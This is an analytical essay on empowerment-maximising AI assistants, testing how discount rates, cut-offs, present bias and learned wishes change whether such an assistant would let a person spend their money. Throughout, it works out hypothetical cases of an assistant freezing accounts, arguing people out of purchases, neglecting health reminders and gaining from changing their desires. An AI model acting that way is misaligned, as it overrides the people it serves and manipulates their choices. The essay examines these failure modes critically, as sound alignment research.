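In his reply to Byrnes, Cannell suggested a remedy: designers could keep the empowerment formula but tune the assistant's discount rate to match the human one. The assistant would then prefer that a person "sacrifice some long term optionality/wealth for some short term optionality/wealth". His case for the objective depends on empowerment converging with people's own goals, and he warned that too much discounting would break that convergence, so he concentrated on the long term.

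A human discount rate would make the assistant less patient, so it would give up some of the person's options in ten years to give them more options this year. The objective still wouldn't count enjoyment, so the assistant's best plan would still be to spend nothing on it, as it is at every other discount factor above 0.

### Buying options for this year

Suppose a person with $100,000 can spend $20,000 on hiring a camper van for a year. The van lets them reach many more places this year, and once they return it they have only the smaller savings. Call the increase in this year's empowerment *b* bits. Under the logarithmic rule, having 80 per cent as much money lowers their empowerment by 0.32 bits in every later year. The assistant therefore favours the hire when

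*b* > 0.32 × γ/(1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Discount rate per year | Bits the van must add | Increase in this year's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.32 | 1.25 times |
| 0.6 | 67% | 0.48 | 1.4 times |
| 0.8 | 25% | 1.3 | 2.4 times |
| 0.9 | 11% | 2.9 | 7.5 times |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 6.1 | 69 times |
| 0.99 | 1% | 31.9 | 3.9 billion times |

At a γ of 0.6, the van has to add only about half a bit, or 40 per cent more reachable states this year. At 0.95, it has to multiply them about seventyfold, which hardly any purchase could do. Lowering γ can therefore make an assistant much more willing to let the person spend money on short-lived options.

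Suppose the person would rather spend the $20,000 on a cruise they have looked forward to for years, and the cruise adds no options. Then *b* is 0, and the assistant opposes the cruise at every γ above 0. If the van adds half a bit, an assistant with a γ of 0.6 favours it even if the person hates driving and would leave it parked.

### Income and lasting benefits

The table assumes that the person has no other income, that their money grows at the same percentage rate whether or not they hire the van, and that the van's benefit ends with the year. Equal growth keeps their wealth at 80 per cent of what it would have been without the hire. If larger fortunes earned better returns, the gap would widen, and the van would have to add more bits to make up for it.

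Income has the opposite effect. Suppose the person earns no interest but saves $10,000 from their salary at the end of each year. A year after hiring the van they have $90,000 instead of $110,000, and after ten years they have $180,000 instead of $200,000. The loss shrinks from 0.29 bits to 0.15. At a γ of 0.95, the van now has to add about 2.6 bits instead of 6.1, which means it has to multiply the person's options by about six instead of seventy. The same assistant is therefore much stricter with a retired person who lives on savings than with someone who has a steady salary.

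How long the benefit lasts matters even more. If the purchase adds *b* bits a year for *k* years, starting this year, the assistant favours it when

*b* > 0.32 × γ/(1 − γᵏ)

| How long the benefit lasts | Bits a year needed at γ = 0.6 | Bits a year needed at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.48 | 6.1 |
| 5 years | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| For good | 0.19 | 0.31 |

If the person bought a van that lasted ten years for the same $20,000, a patient assistant would require a gain of about three-quarters of a bit a year. For a permanent benefit, the discount factor makes little difference, because the gain and the loss both last for ever and the gain starts only a year earlier. Tuning the discount factor therefore mainly affects options that soon expire.

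### A less patient assistant interferes less

The advantage of a lower γ is that the assistant gains less by stopping the person from spending. If freezing the person's account reduces their empowerment by 1 bit, as assumed earlier, an assistant with a γ of 0.6 would freeze it only to prevent a purchase of more than about 37 per cent of their wealth. With a γ of 0.95, it would freeze the account to prevent any purchase of more than 3.6 per cent.

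An assistant with a human discount rate would also argue less. Talking the person out of the cruise gains the assistant 6.1 bits at a γ of 0.95 and about 0.5 bits at 0.6. If the argument took up an evening the person could have spent on other things, and that subtracted 1 bit, only the assistant with a γ of 0.95 would have a reason to start it.

The incentive to change the person's desires falls the most. An assistant with a γ of 0.95 gains about 122 bits by ending a person's habit of spending 20 per cent of their wealth every year, while one with a γ of 0.6 gains only about 1.2 bits. The incentive remains, but it is about a hundred times weaker, so even a small penalty on manipulation could outweigh it.

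Someone who wants to make their own decisions about money would be better off with the less patient assistant. It doesn't interfere with those decisions because it gives little weight to the years when they will be poorer, and that low weight has other consequences.

### Slow harms

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a constant discount factor can stand for an agent's risk of death. An assistant with a γ of 0.6 a year therefore plans as if the person had a 40 per cent chance of dying every year. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives a rule of thumb that such an agent plans 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 20 years at a γ of 0.95 and two and a half years at 0.6.

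Many harms take longer than that to appear. Suppose a person has high blood pressure. Treatment would reduce their empowerment by 0.5 bits this year, because it takes time and effort. Without treatment, they would lose 1 bit a year, starting in ten years. With a γ of 0.95, the assistant counts the later loss as 12 bits and books the appointment. With a γ of 0.6, it counts that loss as 0.015 bits, so it has no reason to remind the person about treatment and a small reason to talk them out of it.

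Savings can disappear in the same way. Suppose the person can hire a van every year for 20 per cent of whatever they have, and it adds 0.5 bits. An assistant with a γ of 0.6 favours hiring it every time. By the assistant's own measure of their options, the person is 0.5 bits ahead of where they would be without the van in the first year and 0.18 bits ahead in the second. They are 0.14 bits behind in the third year and fall further behind every year after that. After ten years they have about $10,700 left.

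An equally impatient person in the savings model would spend 40 per cent of their wealth every year and have only about $600 left by then, but they would have spent the rest on things they enjoyed. The person who followed the assistant's advice might have spent nearly $90,000 on vans they didn't want to drive.

Discounting also weakens Cannell's convergence argument. People with different long-term goals may all do well to save this year, but one may want to sleep this weekend and another to sail, and an assistant has to know which. An outcome ten years away keeps 60 per cent of its value at a γ of 0.95, but only 0.6 per cent at 0.6. As γ falls, the assistant's choices depend more on the near future, where people's goals have least in common, which is the divergence that Cannell warned about.

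*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a link between effective empowerment and a person's average reward, but the proof also requires a large γ. A designer who lowers γ to match an impatient person may therefore lose the guarantee.

### A cut-off date instead of a discount rate

A designer could instead give every year full weight up to some cut-off date and no weight afterwards. Cannell relied on "some reasonable future time cutoff" to define the long term. Zhao objected that a short cut-off is myopic and a long one never lets the person spend, and also expected edge cases around the cut-off.

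Suppose the assistant in the van example adds up the person's empowerment in every year up to and including 2048. If *n* counted years remain after the current one, hiring the van lowers the total by 0.32 × *n* bits. To make up for this, an offer that the person must take or lose in 2028 has to add 6.4 bits. In 2045 it has to add about 1 bit, and in 2048 any gain is enough. In that last year the assistant would favour spending the person's entire savings on a slightly larger van. It would also have a reason to arrange loans that fall due in 2049 and to cancel medical check-ups whose benefits come later.

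With a discount factor, the assistant's standard stays the same from year to year. An assistant with a γ of 0.95 requires 6.1 bits every time, the same as an assistant whose cut-off is 19 years away. The person never reaches a final year in which the assistant gives no weight to the following year.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime. An agent gives no weight to what happens after that, since "presumably the agent is then retired". This is reasonable for a program that its owners plan to switch off, but an assistant with such a cut-off would disregard what happens afterwards to a person who will probably still be alive the following year. Lattimore and Hutter note that a fixed lifetime also requires the designer to know the right date beforehand.

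### A cut-off that moves

To avoid a final year, the designer could have the assistant always count the next ten years, but the assistant would then postpone spending forever. Suppose the person can hire the van in any year, and it adds 0.5 bits in that year. If they hire it now, they lose 0.32 bits in each of the nine later years that count, or 2.9 bits in total. If they hire it in the last year of the window, they gain 0.5 bits and lose nothing that the assistant counts. The best plan is therefore to hire the van in nine years' time. A year later, the window has moved on by a year, and the best plan is again to wait nine years.

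Lattimore and Hutter give a similar example. An agent can collect a reward of 1/2 at once, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two steps, and so on, but it can collect only once. An agent that looks two steps ahead always plans to wait one more step, so it never collects. By their formula, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would wait three steps and collect 4/5.

They also prove that the weightings of the future that avoid such changes of plan are those that keep the relative weight of any two future dates the same as time passes. If 2040 counts twice as much as 2050 today, it must still count twice as much in 2039. A ten-year window breaks this rule, because each year it gives full weight to a date that had no weight the year before. If the weight of a date depends only on how far away it is, a constant discount factor is the only weighting that follows the rule. On this point, Cannell's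 proposal is better than a moving window. If hiring the van is worthwhile, an assistant with a constant γ below 1 favours doing it now, since waiting makes the gain count for less.

Experiments offer some further support for discounting. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a gridworld, first to seek their own empowerment and then to reach particular squares. The first stage sped up the second, but it helped less when they measured empowerment over a horizon that was too short or too long. Within 32 steps, an agent could reach most squares from almost anywhere, so nearly every square had the same empowerment score. Salge and colleagues had called this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" in their survey, because an agent that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

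Schneider and colleagues replaced the single horizon with a sum over many horizons that gives longer ones less weight. The sum worked better, and the results hardly depended on the discount factor, so they used 0.95 throughout.

An assistant that manages someone's money probably can't rely on that last finding. The agent in the gridworld could always walk back to where it had been, but a person who has spent $20,000 can't get it back by waiting. In the van example, the assistant asks for half a bit with a discount of 0.6 and six bits with 0.95. The discount in the experiment also applies to how far ahead each square's options extend, while the one in the savings model applies to the later years in which the person has options.

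Research on empowerment gives some support to Zhao's doubt that a cut-off that adapts to the situation would be easy to build. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) tells designers to choose the time horizon separately for each domain. An assistant that runs a household might need a horizon of a few seconds to decide where to stand, a few months to plan a garden and several decades to manage a pension. These domains also overlap, since a day spent in the garden can affect the person's back for years.

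A simple way to adapt the cut-off is to let it grow with age. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* considers this for an artificial agent, and remarks that people aged *k* usually seem to plan at most about *k* years ahead. Simulations in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) confirmed that a growing horizon affects when an agent collects distant rewards.

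The rule may suit a machine that could run indefinitely, but it would suit an ageing person's assistant poorly, because it would be strictest with the people who have the least time left to use their money. An assistant that looked 20 years ahead for a 20-year-old would require the van to add 6.4 bits, while one that looked 85 years ahead for an 85-year-old would require 27.

The cut-off could instead move closer as the person ages, so that it always falls on their likely date of death. But that brings back the odd final year, and a person who outlived the forecast could find that the assistant had helped them spend everything.

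A more careful version would weight each future year by the chance that the person will still be alive. This needs no sudden cut-off, and it satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition as long as the forecast doesn't change. If an 85-year-old has a 10 per cent chance of dying each year, the weights fall as they would with γ = 0.9, and the van has to add 2.9 bits. The assistant would be less strict with the 85-year-old than with a healthy 40-year-old, as most people would want. It would still oppose the cruise, because the cruise adds no options at any age.

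## Whose discount rate, and how would it be measured?

To use Cannell's remedy, a designer needs a figure for the human discount rate. Economists have been measuring it for decades, but their estimates differ widely enough to produce very different assistants.

### What experiments have found

In a typical experiment, researchers ask people to choose between $100 today and a larger sum in a year, and then vary the larger sum. Someone who takes the $100 when the alternative is $130, but waits when it is $136, has a discount rate between 30 and 36 per cent.

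*Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) collects 927 estimates from 56 studies. Their mean is 80 per cent a year and their median is 37 per cent, with a range from −40 to 1,370 per cent. Negative rates are rare and often come from questions about unpleasant things, such as a fine or an illness, that people would rather get over with.

Matousek and colleagues think the published discount rates are too high on average. Researchers may discard a rate of zero or below as implausible, but a very high rate is less obviously wrong. Four of the newer methods of correcting for this bias gave mean rates between 14.5 and 33 per cent, and they prefer 33 per cent as the most cautious correction. The correction is uncertain, partly because many experiments only offer larger sums for waiting, so they could not detect a negative rate.

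The table applies these figures to two earlier examples, the one-year van hire and the account freeze that costs the person 1 bit.

| Estimate | Rate per year | γ | Bits the van must add | Assistant freezes the account for purchases above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of published estimates | 80% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 43% of wealth |
| Median of published estimates | 37% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 23% of wealth |
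| Preferred corrected mean | 33% | 0.75 | 0.98 | 20% of wealth |
| Lowest corrected mean | 14.5% | 0.87 | 2.2 | 10% of wealth |

The same data give a discount rate of 33 per cent or 14.5 per cent, depending on the statistical correction. If the person wants to spend 20 per cent of their wealth on a holiday, an assistant using the higher rate only just leaves the account open, while one using the lower rate freezes it.

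The measured discount rate also depends on the experiment. Matousek and colleagues found that people are less patient about health than about money, that laboratory experiments give higher rates than field experiments, and that students appear less patient than broader samples. An assistant that maximises empowerment discounts a person's future options, which people may not discount at the same rate as money.

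### One rate for each country?

A designer might hope to do better with a national average. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people in 61 countries similar choices. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. For those who took the $500, the delayed sum rose to $600 and, if they still refused, $750. For those who chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. In other countries, the researchers adjusted the sums to local incomes. The money was hypothetical, which may have affected the answers, although Matousek and colleagues found no systematic difference between real and hypothetical rewards.

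From these and similar questions, Ruggeri and colleagues gave each person a score from 0 to 19, where 19 means always choosing to receive money sooner and pay later. Country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. But differences between countries explained at most a fifth of the variation in scores, so a person's nationality is a poor guide to their patience.

People also discounted more in countries with high inflation or inequality, but they may care no less about the future. If prices rise by 50 per cent a year, $750 next year buys only what $500 buys today, so even a perfectly patient person gains nothing by waiting. A designer who mistook taking the $500 now for impatience would build an assistant that gave too little weight to the person's later years.

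### Present bias

So far, each person has had a single rate. Many people, however, are much less patient about a delay that starts now than about an equally long delay that starts later. Economists call this present bias, and often describe it with the beta–delta model. Something that happens now has a weight of 1, and something *t* periods away has a weight of

β × γᵗ

β is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of everything except the present. (Economists often write δ for γ, which gives the model its name.) If β = 1, this is ordinary discounting.

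In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimate β at 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.75 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). A lower β means more bias towards the present, so people are more biased for other rewards than for money.

A person with a γ of 0.99 a month and a β of 0.75 for restaurant meals can have a dinner worth 80 tonight or a better one worth 100 next month. The later dinner counts for 0.75 × 0.99 × 100, or about 74, so they choose tonight's. If they have to choose now between the same two dinners in twelve and thirteen months, the values are about 53 and 66, so they choose the better one. But if they can choose again when the twelve months are up, they will switch to the earlier one. With money and a β of 0.938, the same person would wait for $100 rather than take $80 now, because the $100 counts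 for about 93.

An experimenter who expresses this person's attitude to dinners as an annual discount rate will get about 3,500 per cent for a delay of one month, 50 per cent for one year and 16 per cent for ten years. Without the present bias, the rate would be about 13 per cent for every delay.

An assistant that copied the bias would also keep changing its plans. With this person's β and γ, it favours hiring the van this year if the van adds more than 1.9 bits, but plans to hire it in a future year only if it adds more than 2.5 bits. If the van adds 2 bits, the assistant hires it this year and plans never to hire it again, but next year it hires the van again and makes the same plan.

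### The impulse or the plan?

The designer could instead match the patience that people show when they plan ahead. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the choice with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that has a reward of 30. The person uses hyperbolic discounting, another common model of human impatience, which gives a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *t*).

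Before buying, they value the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is worth doing. At the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

Skalse and Abate describe three ways in which such a person might behave. A resolute person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they don't buy the membership. All three have the same tastes and discounting, so an assistant can't tell from these alone which behaviour to support.

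There is a good case for holding the person to their plan to exercise, because they support it at every earlier date and object only when the effort is due. Many people also ask others to hold them to such plans. But the person at the gym has to make the effort, and they may have learned something since they signed up, such as that their knee hurts. An assistant should probably give more weight to a plan that the person still endorses when they think it over, and let them revise it.

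For an assistant that maximises empowerment, though, copying the more considered rate worsens the conflict over spending. In the example of the person who discounts dinners, an assistant that copies their choices about a one-year delay has a rate of 50 per cent, and it freezes the account only for purchases above about 29 per cent of their wealth. If it copies their patience when planning ahead, its rate is 13 per cent, and it freezes the account for purchases above 8.5 per cent.

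In the savings model, someone with that patience plans to spend about 11 per cent of their wealth each year. If they put the whole year's budget into one trip, the assistant blocks the trip, even though it is part of the plan the designer meant to respect. The discount rate measures only how patient a plan is, while a considered plan also includes what to spend money on and when.

### What choices don't reveal

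Measuring one person's rate is also difficult because impatience is not the only reason to spend early. In the savings model, Ruth has a γ of 0.8 and values spending by its logarithm (σ = 1), so she spends 20 per cent of her wealth every year. Omar spends the same share, even though he is much more patient, with a γ of 0.95. Extra spending loses its value more slowly for him (his σ is about 0.23), so he is more willing to concentrate his enjoyment in a few years.

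If Ruth and Omar each start with $100,000, each spends $20,000 in the first year, $16,000 in the second and about $2,700 in the tenth. No one could distinguish them by their spending, however long the record. An assistant that copied Ruth's γ would require the van to add 1.3 bits, while one that copied Omar's would require 6.1 bits.

If Ruth's and Omar's savings start to earn 2 per cent a year, Ruth still spends 20 per cent of her wealth, while Omar cuts his spending to about 14.5 per cent. To tell such people apart, an assistant would therefore have to observe them under different interest rates or run an experiment. Their tastes would also have to stay the same throughout, and tastes often change. A person with a γ of 0.95 and logarithmic values would also spend 20 per cent in a year when spending mattered nearly five times as much as usual, perhaps because of a wedding.

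The same problem affects the published estimates. Matousek and colleagues note that researchers usually assume each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, and that the estimated rate is biased if this assumption is false. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $133 in a year, and would spend either sum on the day it arrived. The usual assumption gives a discount rate of 33 per cent. If the value of money to them is proportional to its square root, the rate is only 15 per cent. Someone who needs $100 for today's rent may also choose it over $133 in a year, however patient they are.

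Mistakes about discounting also cause problems in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to learn what people want by inferring a reward function from their behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the program assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be close to the true one.

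A simplified example shows why. A program observes a woman whose γ is 0.95, but assumes that it is 0.94. It has to consider the possibility that she gains 94 whenever she enters her garden and loses 100 when she leaves it one step later. At a γ of 0.94, the gain and loss cancel out and wouldn't affect her behaviour, so the program can't rule them out by watching her. At her real γ, they add up to a loss of 1. If both numbers are a thousand times larger, they still cancel out at 0.94, but the loss at 0.95 is 1,000. A program that inferred this reward function and then planned with her real γ would keep her out of the garden, even though she might love it.

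This worst-case result assumes that the person's actions affect what happens and that the program considers every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might help, but a designer would have to be sure that the true one was not among them. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that a wrong discount factor can change which behaviour appears best, but did not determine how much harm a very small error could do.

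Their work on the gym example also shows that, even if the program knows exactly how someone with present bias discounts, observing their choices does not provide enough information to work out what would be best for them under a more patient way of discounting. This holds for nearly all tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps, provided that the two ways of discounting give the next step a different weight relative to the present. An assistant meant to serve the person's considered plan would therefore need evidence beyond their impulsive choices, such as what they say about their plans.

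An assistant that maximises empowerment does not infer a reward function, so these theorems do not apply to it directly. But Ruth and Omar show that such an assistant still can't infer a discount rate from behaviour without assuming something about what people value. Matching a human rate therefore brings back some of the problem that empowerment was meant to avoid.

### Two people with different rates

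Many assistants would serve a household or a team. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a robot that works for Alice and her husband Bob, who may not be equally patient.

Suppose Alice has a γ of 0.5 a year and Bob has a γ of 0.9, and the assistant adds up their empowerment, each discounted at its owner's rate. A car-sharing club offers them a choice between a one-year pass that would add 0.8 bits for each of them this year and a better pass that would add 1 bit each next year. This year's pass scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and next year's scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the assistant takes the pass now.

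If the two passes are instead ten and eleven years away, they score 0.28 and 0.31, and the assistant plans to wait for the better one. When the tenth year arrives, it recalculates and takes the worse pass. Neither Alice nor Bob has a present bias, but an assistant that adds up their interests in this way behaves as if it has one.

Pitis shows how harmful this can be using the example of one person with two aims, work and play. Play is worth 0.5 each day, with a γ of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 each day, with a γ of 0.9.

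| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the table looks the same, so the person plays again. They end up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

He then proves that the difficulty is general. He requires a combined objective to produce rational choices under uncertainty and plans that are never reversed, and to rank two plans equally whenever everyone it serves is indifferent between them. It must also take account of every person and work whatever their preferences are. No objective can meet all these requirements if people's discount factors may differ and there are at least three really different courses of action. An objective can meet them if everyone has the same discount factor.

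The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the present situation and action, so Pitis lets the assistant take account of the past. In the work and play example, it would remember that the person has already had their day of play. For Alice and Bob, it could keep using the weights from the day it started. After ten years, Alice's interests would have a weight of about 0.001 and Bob's about 0.35. The assistant would never reverse its plans, but it would count Bob's interests more than 350 times as heavily as Alice's, only because he was more patient at the start. Pitis also proposes a method that trades some consistency for more fairness between generations.

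A couple could avoid all this by agreeing on one rate. They might well accept that for a joint savings account, but the agreed rate would not be either person's own.

### The rates that language models use

An assistant built on a language model might use a discount rate that nobody set. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner. When asked how it had reached its answer, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate common in human experiments. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it produced an answer, but if this one was accurate, the model was applying an average person's discount rate to whoever was asking.

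Other models may have no stable rate to apply. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports tests in which models chose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. A consistent chooser should become more willing to wait as the extra payment grows relative to the delay. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, did not. Some of them were small, such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, so the most capable models may do better.

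*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) points out that the mathematical functions that describe human discounting may not suit AI systems. It recommends checking whether a model's preferences stay stable across contexts before comparing them with people's.

*EconEvals* (2025) describes a test closer to what an assistant would have to do. The model chooses on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers measure the model's default by calculating the interest rate that best fits its choices. A second version tests whether the model can apply the user's own annual interest rate when the instructions state it.

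Asking the person for their discount rate avoids much of the guesswork. The designer could also fix the rate at the start, so that the assistant would have no incentive to change it by making the person more patient. But few people know their discount rate, and someone who sensibly asks for 5 per cent when discussing their pension may not want the same rate applied to plans for next weekend.

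## Can the person's own wishes be added to the objective?

A discount rate changes how much an assistant weighs a person's options in different years, but a cruise that adds no options still has no value to the assistant. Cannell's preferred remedy, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, is for the assistant to learn what people want in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term. The assistant could then value the cruise directly because the person wants it.

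His view that near-term wishes are easier to model is plausible. An assistant can watch someone choose dinner hundreds of times a year and see what they leave on the plate, but it sees them retire only once. Tastes also have less time to change by next weekend than by 2060.

Near-term wishes can still be hard to read. In the experiments with heavy blocks, an assistant that guessed the person's goal sometimes put a block on that goal, although it was only a few steps away. More fundamentally, JenniferRM thinks people are too confused to have a true utility function, meaning one consistent way of scoring outcomes that explains all their choices. If she is right, the assistant would be learning to approximate something that doesn't exist. But it can still notice that someone has talked about a cruise for years without having a complete account of their values.

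Weighing the person's wishes against their empowerment is harder. At a γ of 0.95, a cruise that costs 20 per cent of the person's wealth lowers their later empowerment by a discounted total of 6.1 bits. Suppose the assistant estimates their enjoyment at 10 points. It favours the cruise if a bit counts for one point, but opposes it if a bit counts for two, because the loss is then 12.2 points. The definition of empowerment doesn't set how many points a bit is worth. *AvE* reports that its copilot hovered when empowerment had too much weight.

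Cannell compares choosing an expensive meal to a bidding contest between two groups of neurons, with a part of the brain called the basal ganglia deciding the winner. People may decide this way, but a designer would still have to find out how much weight each group carries.

### How much weight should options have?

The savings model shows what the weight does. Suppose the assistant scores each period by adding the person's enjoyment of what they spend, ln *c*, to their empowerment, ln *W*, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda):

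ln *c* + λ ln *W*

Natural logarithms keep the algebra short. They measure empowerment in units of about 1.44 bits, which changes the size of λ but nothing else.

The method is the same as for the person's own plan. Let the best total from wealth *W* be *A* + *B* ln *W*. The best amount to spend is again *W*/(1 + γ*B*), but now *B* = 1 + λ + γ*B*, because wealth also earns a score in its own right. So *B* = (1 + λ)/(1 − γ), and the best spending is

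*c* = *W* × (1 − γ)/(1 + γλ)

When λ = 0, this is the person's own rule. In the table, the person and the assistant both have a γ of 0.95, which is a discount rate of 5.3 per cent. The third column shows how much worse the assistant's plan is for the person, measured as the share of their starting wealth they could lose and still do as well under their own plan as under the assistant's. The last column gives the discount rate at which the assistant would spend 5 per cent.

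| Weight on empowerment (λ) | Share spent each year | Cost to the person | Discount rate needed to spend 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 17% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 61% | 31.6% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 77% | 57.9% |

Once the person's wishes are added, the objective no longer favours spending nothing, and a small weight λ on empowerment does the person hardly any harm. But if the assistant copies the person's discount rate, it gets the wrong answer whenever λ is above 0. Its discount rate has to be 1 + λ times the person's. For example, if the person's γ is 0.95 and λ = 1, the assistant needs a γ of about 0.905.

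This happens because the objective counts the benefit of saving twice. The person saves to buy things they will enjoy later, and the first term already includes the full value of those purchases. The second term then rewards the same savings again.

Raising the assistant's discount rate corrects the spending but distorts other decisions. At λ = 5, correcting the spending requires a γ of 0.76. The later harm from untreated high blood pressure then counts for only 0.27 bits, less than the 0.5 bits lost through treatment, so judging by options alone, the assistant has no reason to book the appointment. Reducing λ would be better.

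There is still a case for keeping λ a little above 0. The learned part may leave out wishes the assistant has never seen, such as a sudden need to fly home to a sick parent, and a reserve of money helps with nearly all of them. On this view, λ should be smaller when the assistant knows the person better, because the learned part then leaves out fewer wishes.

### Dividing the years

Cannell's wording also suggests a different arrangement, in which learned wishes count only in the near future and empowerment only after that. Suppose the assistant scores ln *c* this year and λ ln *W* in every later year, and discounts at the person's own γ of 0.95. It then does best to spend 1/(1 + 19λ) of their wealth this year. With λ = 1 that is exactly 5 per cent, so copying the person's rate works under this arrangement.

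The logarithmic model is the best case for Cannell's convergence argument. In it, the empowerment score and the value to the person of the wealth they carry forward are both proportional to the logarithm of that wealth, so the score can stand in for the value if the weight λ is right. With λ = 2 the share falls to 2.6 per cent, and with λ = 0.5 it rises to 9.5 per cent.

If the dividing line is a fixed date, the assistant opposes all spending on enjoyment from that date on. If the line moves forward every year, the assistant approves of spending 5 per cent this year and plans for the person to spend nothing from next year, but when next year comes it approves of 5 per cent again. The person gets their 5 per cent each year as long as nobody acts on the plan.

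But the assistant has a reason to persuade the person today to give up all spending from next year onwards, because it would gain a discounted total of about 27 bits. It would help someone who decided on Friday to go away for the weekend, but try to talk someone out of booking next summer's holiday.

Zhao instead considered an assistant with two modes, one that empowers the person and another that works out their goal and helps them reach it. A third component would switch from the first mode to the second when the person means to commit to something. He thought this design had many problems of its own. For example, an assistant in the first mode has a reason to talk the person out of committing, so the second mode might never start.

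### What an option is worth

These mixtures add enjoyment and options together as if they were separate goods. Economists can value options without giving them a separate weight. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a set of options and later choose from it, like a diner who picks a restaurant before knowing how hungry they will be.

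Someone who knows exactly what they will want has no reason to pay for a longer menu, because a menu is only as good to them as its best dish. Kreps considered people who never mind having extra options, and who may prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Such people behave as if they were unsure of their own future tastes and valued a set *X* at

value of *X* = sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × max over *x* in *X* of *u*(*x*, *s*)

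Here *s* is a taste the person might turn out to have, *p*(*s*) is its probability, and *u*(*x*, *s*) is how much they would then value option *x*. A set of options is worth the expected value of the best choice from it.

For example, a person might have a voucher that is worth 6 to them today and expires tomorrow night. Each way to use it tomorrow is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and they will know which before they choose. If there is only one way to use it tomorrow, keeping it is worth 5 on average, so they should use it today. If there are two independent ways, the chance that at least one is worth 10 is three-quarters, so keeping it is worth 7.5 on average and they should wait.

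| Uses available tomorrow | Average value of keeping the voucher | Best choice | Empowerment tomorrow if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | Use it today | 1 bit |
| Two, independent | 7.5 | Keep it | 1.6 bits |
| Two, always worth the same as each other | 5 | Use it today | 1.6 bits |
| Three, independent | 8.75 | Keep it | 2 bits |

The last column counts letting the voucher expire as one more outcome. Using the voucher today leaves 0 bits tomorrow, so an assistant that maximises tomorrow's empowerment keeps the voucher in every case. Empowerment is also the same for two uses whether or not they are independent, although a second use that is good only when the first is good adds nothing for the person.

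In this account, a person's patience affects whether they wait. If the wait were a year, a person with a γ of 0.75 would value the two independent uses at about 5.6 and use the voucher now. A person with a γ of 0.95 would value them at about 7.1 and wait.

The person also eventually stops waiting. Suppose the voucher never expires and has only one use, which is worth either 10 or 0 each day with equal chance. With a γ of 0.95 per day, keeping the voucher is worth about 9, so the person should refuse the 6 on offer today and use the voucher on the first day when the use is worth 10. An assistant that followed this rule would help them save the voucher until that day and then use it.

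*Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends the theory to repeated decisions, such as how much to spend and save when people don't know how much they will want to spend later. In one version the chances of each future taste stay the same, and in another they depend on the present taste. In the savings model, if spending matters half as much as usual in a random half of years and one and a half times as much in the rest, and γ is 0.95, the person's best plan is to spend 2.6 per cent of their wealth in a year when spending matters less and 7.3 per cent in a year when it matters more. They save partly so that they can spend more in the years when it matters more.

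POWER leaves out present enjoyment. An assistant that values options as Kreps does has to count the enjoyment a person gets from what they choose, or it would oppose every choice, since choosing one option means giving up others.

The drawback of this remedy is that the assistant must know something about what the person might want, and empowerment was attractive because it didn't require that. The assistant needs a rough idea of how much the theatre or the restaurant could be worth to the person, and how likely that is. It doesn't have to predict which one they will want tomorrow, because they make that choice themselves.

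People's choices give some evidence about what they might want later. A traveller who pays $60 extra for a refundable ticket must think there is a fair chance they won't want to go. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, prove that a rich enough set of choices between menus determines, in an essentially unique way, the future tastes a person considers possible. Kreps's simpler set of choices could not do this. The theorem assumes an observer who knows all the person's preferences between menus, but a real assistant would see only a few of them.

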